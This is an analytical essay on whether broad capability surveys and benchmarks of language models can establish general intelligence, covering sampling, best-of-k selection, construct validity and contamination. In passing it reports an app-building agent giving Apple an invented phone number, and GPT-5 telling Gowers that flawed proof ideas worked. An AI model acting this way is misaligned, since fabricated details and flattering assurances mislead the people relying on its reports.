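# Can broad surveys of what language models can do show that they have general intelligence?

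## Background: capability surveys, AGI and the language of measurement

Large language models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. Users can ask them for almost anything in ordinary language, and the better models can write computer code, prove theorems, compose verse and pass professional exams. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though researchers dispute the exact meaning. The question is whether one model's ability to write a proof in the style of Shakespeare, correct a faulty program and pass the bar exam would show that it has general intelligence.

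Many people draw large conclusions from what language models can do. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and its ability to match or beat humans at bar exams and academic olympiads gives the impression that AGI is near, according to the University of South Australia's *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?* That impression could be correct, but whether the evidence supports it depends on how the examples came about and what "general intelligence" means. Researchers have disagreed sharply about both.

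### Surveys and benchmarks

The best-known argument of this kind is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long study of an early version of GPT-4 that Sébastien Bubeck and his team at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. According to Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence*, the team gave the model dozens of diverse challenges. GPT-4 wrote mathematical proofs in Shakespearean style and navigated a virtual map from written instructions. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) describes another example, in which the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and received a plausible plan. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, and the researchers stressed that GPT-4 needed no special prompting.

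They concluded from this record that one could view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. Axios quotes them as defining AGI as systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. They cautioned that GPT-4 was only a first step towards increasingly general systems, as The Decoder reported at the time. Microsoft was the first of the big technology firms to release research making such a claim, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate*, which relays a New York Times report.

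A capability survey reports a model's performance on many varied tasks that the researchers chose themselves, often through worked examples rather than scored samples. A benchmark is more regimented. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The designers fix the problems and the scoring rule beforehand, so another team can give a second model the same test, and each failure lowers the score. Researchers conducting a survey can follow up an interesting answer, abandon a dull line of questions and leave the reader to judge a transcript or a picture.

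Some benchmarks are at least as broad as many capability surveys. The Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), which Google researchers organized in 2022, has around 200 tests from fields such as mathematics, linguistics and psychology. Google's PaLM model already beat humans at nearly two-thirds of those tests when the benchmark came out. Readers of that result know how many tests there were and how many the model fell short on.

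One reason to prefer the looser method is that benchmarks soon stop being useful. Eisenstein gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can resolve ambiguities that people barely notice, such as who was not available in "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available". Machines matched or exceeded human scores in less than a decade. A wider battery of language tests called GLUE followed in 2018, then a harder edition called SuperGLUE. Models soon overtook people on both, partly because developers could train them intensively for tests whose content everyone knew. A high score no longer showed whether a model understood language or had practiced for the test. *Can ChatGPT Reason?*, Sony Interactive Entertainment's review of the Microsoft paper, says the team chose an approach closer to psychology for a related reason, which is that better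 scores on existing tasks, however impressive, do not show where the threshold for intelligence lies.

An advantage of the looser method is that researchers can base a follow-up on the model's own earlier answer, which a list of questions drawn up in advance does not allow. In the survey's most famous example, Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 to write code that would draw a unicorn. They then altered the code heavily, removed the horn, and asked the model to restore it. GPT-4 succeeded, which required finding the part of the unfamiliar code that drew the head, working out where a horn belongs and which way it points, and editing the program accordingly.

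The drawback is that others cannot easily check the result. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested and how OpenAI had trained it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of claims for language models, argued in an essay on the site of Communications of the ACM that outsiders cannot seriously test the claim that GPT-4 has a form of general intelligence without access to its training data, because they cannot tell which tasks were new to it. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, told Wired that the paper contained interesting phenomena and then "some really over-the-top claims", as reported in the University of Illinois' *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Other critics objected to the choice of tasks.

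Marcus also objected to the wording. If GPT-4 is an early and incomplete AGI, he asked, why not a calculator, Siri, or ELIZA, the simple chat program of the 1960s? This goes too far as a reply to the definition in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", because a calculator has no broad capabilities. But it does expose a weakness in the wording. The definition includes planning and learning from experience, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4 planned poorly and had no long-term memory. The word "incomplete" allows for these gaps without specifying how much a system can lack and still count as AGI.

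### The history of the term

The term "AGI" has been loosely defined from the start. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace its first use to Mark Gubrud, who wrote about military technology. In his 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilize a confrontation between roughly equal powers, because a fully automated arms industry would put each side under pressure to build up first. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition depends on whether a general or a factory manager could replace a person with the system.

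The second coinage came from inside AI research. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so" and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book describes AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers created it. Gubrud's definition does not include the requirement to learn to solve new problems. A system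 built with every skill it needed might replace human workers throughout an army and still fail the book's definition, because it would never have learned anything new.

Goertzel liked the name's echo of the "g factor", or general factor, which is psychologists' term for a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among people's scores on different tests. But he concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. He also concedes that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg later helped to collect more than 70 definitions of the word.

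The term AGI has been in use for two decades. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) observes that AI researchers still disagree about what it means and whether it means anything coherent, while governments and the largest technology companies base important decisions on what they expect AGI to bring.

### Terms from the theory of testing

Much of the argument about AGI claims uses vocabulary from psychological measurement. A *construct* is a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Body temperature is an everyday example, since a nurse infers it from the number on a thermometer. Reasoning and general intelligence are also constructs.

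An *operational definition* of a property specifies a procedure and the result that counts as having the property. For example, a clinic defines fever operationally if it calls a patient feverish when a thermometer under the tongue shows 38 °C or more. Two nurses who disagree about how ill the patient looks can still agree on whether the patient has a fever by this definition. The threshold may be badly chosen, but it is clear. Neither of the early definitions of AGI is operational. The phrase "varied complex problems" doesn't specify how many problems, how complex they must be, or how often the system must succeed.

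*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended construct. A thermometer in direct sunlight may give the same reading every day at noon and still be a poor measure of the air temperature. Marcus remarked to Eisenstein that it is easy to make a reliable test, meaning one that gives consistent results, but very hard to make a valid one. Benchmark designers often don't address validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

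The *task population* is the full set of tasks that a claim covers, and the test tasks should be drawn from it. A driving examiner watches a candidate for perhaps half an hour on nearby streets, yet the license also covers motorways, snow and darkness. The test is informative to the extent that the half hour resembles the other driving the license allows, and it would be much less informative if candidates could pick the route. Borrowed exam questions can be unrepresentative in the same way. Bean and colleagues point to the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success there does not predict how it will handle larger numbers, which language models find hard. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks.

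A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory during a test. The test result therefore reflects both the model and its harness. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model alone to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and a bare model would not behave as the deployed product does. This is defensible if the resulting claim is also about the whole system.

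### Three inferences

With these terms in hand, the argument from a survey to general intelligence comes apart into three inferences:

1. From examples to all tasks: the model did well on the tasks that the authors tried, so it would do well across the task population.
2. From answers to abilities: the model gave correct answers to problems that people solve by reasoning or planning, so it can reason or plan.
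3. From abilities to general intelligence: the model has many such abilities, so it has general intelligence.

A survey can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and each needs different evidence. The first is a problem of sampling. Bubeck's team tried dozens of tasks, but AGI concerns almost all cognitive tasks. Further examples strengthen the inference only if they cover kinds of task that the earlier ones missed. The survey's own evidence already ruled out success on every task, since GPT-4 could not solve a Sudoku puzzle and the paper lists other areas in which it consistently had trouble.

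The second inference depends on construct validity. Bubeck looked at the restored unicorn and told Eisenstein that it was "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". Mitchell worries that a machine can pick up subtle statistical associations in language that no human would notice, and use them to reach a correct answer without any understanding. The extreme version of this worry is known as "stochastic parrots", after an influential 2021 paper that described language models as stitching together plausible text by probability alone.

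A reader can share the worry without accepting its extreme version. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in constructed languages. The paper argues that the more plausible explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity, because their designers never clearly established that success requires the ability in the benchmark's name. Another explanation is that the constructed-language tasks call on some other ability, but the paper finds this unconvincing because it regards the abstraction they require as a necessary part of much that people call reasoning. The same question about validity applies to a survey's examples, and it is harder to answer there because often the only evidence is an answer that looks as though reasoning produced it, with no score to examine.

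More testing of the same kind cannot settle the third inference, because it depends on what general intelligence is. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) criticizes treating benchmark performance as a proxy for general intelligence when neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have not agreed on what intelligence is. Some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she says there is no such thing, artificial or natural. In her view, different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, and for the same reason are poor long-term planners. Bubeck's team made the third inference true by definition, because they defined AGI as broad capabilities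 at or above human level. A reader who shares that definition needs to be convinced only of the first two inferences, whereas Gopnik could accept both for every task in the survey and still not accept the conclusion.

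## From chosen examples to a claim about all tasks

GPT-4 put the horn back on the unicorn, so a language model can do that task. This is an existence claim, meaning that the model succeeded at least once. Calling a model "general" is a population claim, about the share of all tasks in a population that the model would complete. Calling it an AGI means claiming that this share is very high. Whether examples support a population claim depends on how they were chosen for the report. A hundred successes could be typical of the model's work, or they could be the best hundred out of ten thousand attempts.

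### What a random sample can show

Suppose researchers define a population of tasks, draw 100 at random, give the model one attempt at each and see no failures. The model may still fail on tasks that were not drawn. If it fails on a fraction p of the population, the probability that it passes all 100 tasks is (1 − p)^100. This is about 37% for a failure rate of 1% and just under 5% for a failure rate of 3%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%, because at any higher rate the model would pass all 100 tasks less than 5% of the time.

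If a model completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 10% for 30 tasks and about 1% for 300.

If the researchers instead chose the 100 tasks themselves and printed 100 successes, the formula no longer applies, and no other formula replaces it. They may have tried 100 tasks and succeeded every time, or they may have tried 1,000 and printed the only 100 successes, which would mean a failure rate of 90%. The reader would see the same transcripts in both cases. Printing 1,000 successes would not help, because the reader still wouldn't know how many tasks the researchers tried. This can happen without dishonesty, since researchers conducting a survey are free to drop dull lines of questioning.

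Success on impressive tasks does not guarantee success on mundane ones, because what people find hard is a poor guide to what is hard for a language model. Someone who can write a proof in Shakespearean verse can almost certainly solve an easy Sudoku, but GPT-4 wrote the proof and could not solve the Sudoku. So even if researchers tend to choose hard tasks, as a defender could reply, that is not good evidence that the model would do better on ordinary ones.

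### Showing the best of several attempts

Researchers can also select among attempts at the same task. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. A survey of 20 domains that printed only the best of ten attempts in each would, on average, show success in about 18 of them, compared with 4 if the model had a single attempt per domain.

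| Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in 20 domains, one attempt each | Expected successes in 20 domains, best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 18 | 20 |

In the last column, a model that succeeds one time in five looks almost as good as one that succeeds nine times in ten. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the chance of success is the same in every domain. If the model always succeeded in four domains and never in the other sixteen, repeated attempts would not change its results. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, and a reader who sees only the best attempts cannot tell where.

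The best of ten attempts is sometimes the right thing to measure. AI researchers report this as "pass@k", the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 20% of the time is very useful to a programmer with an automatic test, because she can run ten candidate programs and keep one that works. At the same success rate, a patient who asks a medical question and cannot check the reply gets a wrong answer four times out of five. Pass@k misleads readers only when they mistake it for the success rate of a single attempt.

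### Criticism of the GPT-4 survey

The tasks in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" raise the first of these worries. An early one was to prove, in rhyming verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is more than two thousand years old and common in textbooks, so the new part of the task was putting it into rhyme, which language models do easily. In another test, the prompt listed functions that GPT-4 could call, such as a web search and a calculator, and GPT-4 called them. But offering a tool in the prompt also hints that it will be useful, so the result does not show how often the model would use a search or a calculator without the hint.

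Bubeck's team also published failures. They asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last line had the words of the first line in reverse order and was still grammatical, and it failed. Levine's *Cargo Cult AI* describes scientific thinking as a rigorous effort to invalidate a hypothesis before drawing conclusions. By that standard, the failed poem is more useful than another success, because the team was looking for something the model could not do. But researchers can't calculate a failure rate from examples they picked, whether failures or successes. The failures show that GPT-4 has trouble with planning, but not what share of all tasks require it.

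Besides complaining about the undisclosed training data, Marcus warned that OpenAI was starting to train its models on users' experiments, which he had heard from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. If so, a team that repeated the published prompts a few months later might be testing a model already trained on them. Success would then be little evidence of how the model handles new cases, which Marcus considers the most important question about these models.

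His conclusion that outsiders cannot seriously test the survey's central claim is too strong. Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the original experiments exactly, but they can still write new tasks and give a random sample of them to the commercial model. That would test the claim about all tasks better than an exact repetition, which would only confirm that GPT-4 could do the tasks Bubeck's team chose. His objection is stronger against the examples, because outsiders cannot judge how novel they are.

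### The case for surveys

Surveys are good at finding abilities that nobody expected, whereas people write benchmarks for abilities they already suspect a model might have. In 2022, probably nobody would have proposed a benchmark to test whether a text predictor can repair a drawing of a unicorn by editing code. Many people believed at the time that language models could not do such things. A single example is enough to refute that belief, without any sampling of tasks. Strange requests also reduce the risk that the model is repeating an answer from its training data, although they do not remove it.

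*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for studying a few tasks closely instead of relying on fixed benchmarks. Benchmarks overstate ability when developers train for the test. They can also understate it, when a model that could do the job is blocked by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or by a service's limit on requests. A human supervisor can clear such obstacles in one long experiment, but can't do so across hundreds of them.

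Their own experiment illustrates the method. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, running as an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by operating software), to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. The researchers attribute four of these to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth to the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details. A record of only success or failure would not have included the invented phone number the agent gave Apple, which the researchers found in the logs, or the sound switch in the finished app that does nothing.

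The experiment cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied. An experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which a team of agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), cost about $20,000. Repeating each a hundred times would cost roughly $100,000 and $2 million, respectively. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for estimating average performance, and that a few well-funded attempts are enough to find out what is possible. Even if the next nine attempts would fail, one success is a useful warning to Apple, which may soon have to deal with large numbers of apps submitted by agents. The researchers told Apple about their success four weeks before they published it.

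They also acknowledge that a single success may show that something is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Nor can a handful of runs rank two models, because one model's results can vary more between runs than the two models' results differ from each other. Their defence therefore supports claims that a model *can* do something, but not the claim that it can do almost everything.

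Another argument for surveys is that variety is itself evidence. A chess program would fail in nineteen of the twenty domains in the table, however many attempts it had. A model that succeeds even once in each of eighteen unrelated domains is not narrow in that way. I think the GPT-4 survey showed this, and it was an important result. But models that are not narrow range from those that usually fail at most tasks to those that rarely fail at any, and the dispute about AGI is about where a model falls in that range.

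### Can any test stand for everything?

Some critics think that better examples would not help, because no collection of tests could represent general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, a character from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through oddly assorted rooms, including one for carrots, and comes to a door labeled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

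Raji and colleagues argue that people who present benchmarks as tests of "general" abilities make the same false promise. Their two main cases are GLUE, a language benchmark, and ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. GLUE's designers had no theory of what understanding a language involves when they chose its tasks. They asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and cut these down to eight or nine, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but about 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". As an example of how far people stretched the results, they note that when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called this an important milestone toward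 general AI.

The paper considers only claims of generality within a single skill, such as vision or language, and not claims about AGI. Its argument applies even more strongly to AGI, because if eight or nine tasks cannot represent the understanding of English, a few dozen cannot represent all human thought.

It is less clear whether the argument also works against random sampling. A finite random sample can support a claim about a much larger population, so it isn't enough to point out that every benchmark is finite. A pollster can interview 1,000 voters and estimate the whole electorate's opinion to within a few percentage points. Similarly, 100 random tasks without a failure give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, whether the population contains ten thousand tasks or ten billion. Another part of the argument is that designers choose tasks arbitrarily. A random draw avoids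 this, provided that there is a list of tasks to draw from.

The main difficulty is listing the tasks. Nobody has a register of cognitive tasks like the pollster's register of voters, and there are many ways to make one. If each of the world's several thousand languages counts as one translation task, for example, a model that handles only the hundred largest fails at nearly all of them. If languages are weighted by number of speakers, the same model succeeds at most translation. Neither count is wrong. "Almost all cognitive tasks" refers to a proportion, which has no definite value until someone decides how to count the tasks. Raji and colleagues say that every data set comes with a perspective, and the same is true of every list of tasks.

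So random sampling can support a claim about a population that someone has described, such as the questions a hospital's patients sent in last year, but not a claim about all tasks. The paper makes a similar recommendation, to use benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context. The task also determines how accurate a system needs to be. The paper quotes the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but that anyone who wants to eat a wild mushroom should ask for 99% or more. By the 3/n rule, establishing 99% accuracy would take about 300 correct identifications in a row.

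A defender of AGI claims could reasonably answer that the lack of one correct list would matter much less if a model did well on random samples from many lists, written by people who disagreed about what to include and how to count it. The remaining disagreement would be about tasks that hardly anyone had thought to include. But someone would have to write those lists and draw the samples, and a survey of chosen examples involves neither step.

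### Later surveys

Researchers kept publishing such surveys after 2023, and some report much more about how they obtained their examples. In *Evaluation of OpenAI o1*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 27 kinds of task, from chip design to art education. They concluded that the results indicate "significant progress towards artificial general intelligence".

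The coding test is the easiest part to assess. The researchers used all twelve problems from three programming contests and counted a problem as solved if any of up to three submissions passed. The model solved ten, and they describe how it failed on the other two. This is good reporting, and the detail helps readers interpret the headline figure of 83.3%. If every problem were equally hard and the submissions were independent, a model with a 45% chance of success per submission would be expected to reach the same score. Even if the twelve problems were a random sample of contest problems, ten successes would be compatible with a true solving rate from about 52% to 98%.

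Other parts of the survey use random samples that are too small to support the conclusions. To test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, Zhong and colleagues drew two items at random from each of five collections, the largest of which has 433,000 items. Two correct answers out of two would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78% on that collection. The abstract also reports 100% accuracy in high-school mathematics, for which the survey lists ten cases. If those ten were a random sample, getting all of them right would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

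For the radiology test, they drew ten reports at random from a hospital's collection of more than 317,000 and asked six models to write the diagnosis. They first tried different wordings of the prompt to find the best one. If they chose the wording using the same reports as in the test, this is another way of showing the best of several attempts. They then measured how far each model's text overlapped with the doctor's. The survey says that o1-preview ranked highest, and it did on two of the three measures, but it came fourth on the third, which counts matching pairs of words. In the first example they print, the model's diagnosis leaves out the shrinking breast mass and the gallstones that the doctor's mentions. In the caption, they praise the model's answer for its organization and its resemblance to human writing.

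The robotics section goes directly from examples to a claim of general ability. Its main example is a short program that sends a four-wheeled robot the same forward speed ten times a second. The researchers say this program illustrates the model's "profound comprehension of robot command structures". But in their abstract they acknowledge occasional errors on simpler problems, which is another reason not to assume that a model that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones.

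By 2025 Bubeck had moved to OpenAI, where he worked on a different kind of survey. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) present case studies by scientists who used the model in their own research. They say they do not want to claim more than the evidence allows. Most of the report is about what GPT-5 can do with an expert's guidance, and it does not try to show that the model has general intelligence.

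Several of the case studies give the number of attempts. In one, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result. The paper proved that a certain property of a standard optimization method holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope of the function being optimized can change. A later version by the human authors raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. GPT-5 Pro correctly proved the result for step sizes up to 1.5/L. Bubeck says that this was his first experiment of this type and that he tried no other paper. This makes the example much more informative, because it rules out the possibility that he tried many papers and reported only the one that worked.

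Another contributor, the physicist Alexandru Lupsasca, asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. It answered, wrongly, that there were none beyond trivial ones. He started a new session, gave it a simpler version of the problem in flat space, and then repeated the original question. This time it found the symmetries, which he had recently worked out himself. The model can therefore get the answer, but its success here depended on a person who knew that the first answer was wrong and which easier problem would help.

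The most systematic case study concerns the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. A website tracks which are still open, but some of those it lists have published solutions that almost everyone has forgotten. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke tried one problem listed as open, and GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first query. Rather than report only this lucky success, they gave GPT-5 every problem on the open list, and it located published solutions to ten. The site listed 685 open problems at the end of October 2025, so this was roughly one or two in every hundred. That fraction isn't the model's success rate, because most of the other problems probably have no published solution. Estimating how often GPT-5 misses a solution would require a set of problems whose solutions people had already located. Mathematicians including Thomas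 Bloom and Terence Tao later began posting unsuccessful searches on the site too.

One skeptical contributor, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, writes that he had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his research, although GPT-5 had saved him time on smaller questions. When he gave it a rough idea for a proof, it tended to respond that the idea worked and to supply details that proved wrong on close inspection.

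Even this report still selects for successes. Bubeck and colleagues set out to document cases in which GPT-5 had contributed to scientific progress, so a scientist who got nothing from a month with the model would have had no case study to write. The report describes failures within its success stories, but it does not give the number of research projects in which GPT-5 was no help.

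## From a correct answer to an ability

A fair random sample would show how often a model answers correctly, but not how it gets its answers. Psychologists use stories like this one with children. A bag is full of popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. What does she think is in the bag? To answer "chocolate", a child has to set aside their own knowledge of what is in the bag and work out what Sam believes. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*.

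In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to several language models and concluded that the best, a version of GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds. In his view, either the tests are valid and the model has theory of mind, or the model lacks it and psychologists may have to scrap tests they have used for decades. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues that this is a false choice. Whether he is right depends on what makes a test valid.

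### Evidence that a test measures an ability

Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic account of constructs in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They held that a construct implies predictions that people who have the attribute will, with some stated probability, act in a certain way in a certain situation.

Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with other interpretations, such as academic ambition. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career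 aims.

Sam's story illustrates the main kinds of evidence. *Content evidence* concerns whether the questions cover the whole construct. Theory of mind includes understanding that people know what they can see, that they tend to believe their friends, and that they sometimes say the opposite of what they mean. A test of a hundred questions about mislabeled bags would leave all of this out.

*Criterion evidence* comes from comparing test scores with an outside measure that people already care about. If the models that do best on Sam's story are also best at noticing what a student has misunderstood, the score is useful for choosing a tutor. But the outside measure can itself be poor. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because its results agreed with teachers' judgments, and later came to trust the test more than the teachers.

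If two tests measure the same construct, their scores should rise and fall together. This agreement is called *convergent evidence*. A model that passes Sam's story should also pass one in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school, and the model must say where John will look for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same requirement to mathematics, where scores on MATH, FrontierMath and AIME should converge if all three measure mathematical reasoning. *Discriminant evidence* shows that a test's scores follow those of unrelated tests less closely. If models' scores on Sam's story matched their scores in ordinary reading comprehension almost perfectly, the story might be measuring reading. Such evidence is hard to get for language models because a newer model is often better than its predecessor at nearly everything.

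Psychologists' evidence that theory-of-mind tests are valid comes from people, and it does not automatically carry over to a system that learned from vastly more text than any child encounters. Ullman uses this point to avoid Kosinski's dilemma. A test can be valid for children without being valid for GPT-3.5, so psychologists can doubt that the model has theory of mind and still use the test with children. The argument does not show that the model lacks theory of mind, but anyone who wants to use the test on models has to validate it for models.

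Few designers of language-model benchmarks do much of this. Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. The experts chose the final 445. Only 35.2% of these compared the new benchmark with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the first step towards convergent evidence. About 31% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 32.4% with human performance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The 53.4% that offered some evidence of validity is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

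These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some used in claims about AGI. Psychology is not a demanding standard for comparison. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either, so nobody knows how valid many popular tests of people are.

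### Other ways to get the right answer

A model that answers "chocolate" may have worked out what Sam believes. The table gives four other explanations, each with a test that would help distinguish it from theory of mind.

| Explanation | How it could produce "chocolate" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contain this story, or a close copy, with the answer | Write new stories after training ends; check whether the model can recite the published one |
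| Familiar template | In most stories about misleading labels, the person believes the label | Keep the form of the story but change a fact that reverses the answer |
| Cue in the wording | "Chocolate" is on the label, the last thing the story mentions | Move or repeat words without changing what Sam knows |
| Help from the prompter | The tester rephrases the question until the model gets it right | Fix the prompt in advance, or let someone who doesn't know the answer ask |

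Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, can happen without cheating because developers train on much of the public internet, where people post test questions. Bean and colleagues add that a model can benefit from remembering part of an answer or closely related material. They give the example of GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems. When other researchers wrote a new set of similar questions, models' scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination.

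Help from a well-meaning tester's prompts is easy to miss. If Lupsasca had published only GPT-5 Pro's final answer about the black hole, readers would not have known that he had used an easier problem to guide the model to it.

A correct result sometimes requires no ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, because doing nothing is enough whenever the scoring program accepts an unchanged booking. An easy check is to run a program that does nothing and see what it scores.

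### Changing the question

Researchers often test the template explanation by perturbing a question, or making a small change that either should not matter to anyone with the ability or should change the answer in an obvious way. Ullman did this with story-based tests that GPT-3.5 had passed. He measured the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". For the original story, it assigned 99% to "chocolate", the correct answer.

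He then made the bag transparent. "Chocolate" still had a probability of 95%, although Sam could now see the popcorn. The probability was 98% when the story said that Sam cannot read, and 97% when Sam believed a friend who had told her to ignore the label because the bag held popcorn. It was still 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and labeled it herself. Four changes to the story about the cat had similar results. In one, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, even though Mark had taken it out himself.

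This is what the template explanation predicts. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh many more successes. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely at 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplication, because it has probably memorized a table. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general procedure for working out what people believe. But Ullman chose the eight stories himself and did not report everything he tried, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them.

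Small details of a prompt can mislead both sides. After the story with the transparent bag, Ullman also tried the ending "She loves eating", and this time GPT-3.5 correctly preferred "popcorn". An earlier draft of the paper had reported a failure here too, apparently because an accidental double space in the prompt made "chocolate" more likely.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made the approach more systematic. They took 11 tasks that language models often do well and changed the conditions while keeping the reasoning the same. Addition in base 9, for example, works like ordinary addition but carries at nine instead of ten, so 15 + 26 is 42. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when prompted to think step by step.

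| Task | Changed condition | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists number their items from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
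| Draw an object with code | Object is upside down | 86% | 51% |

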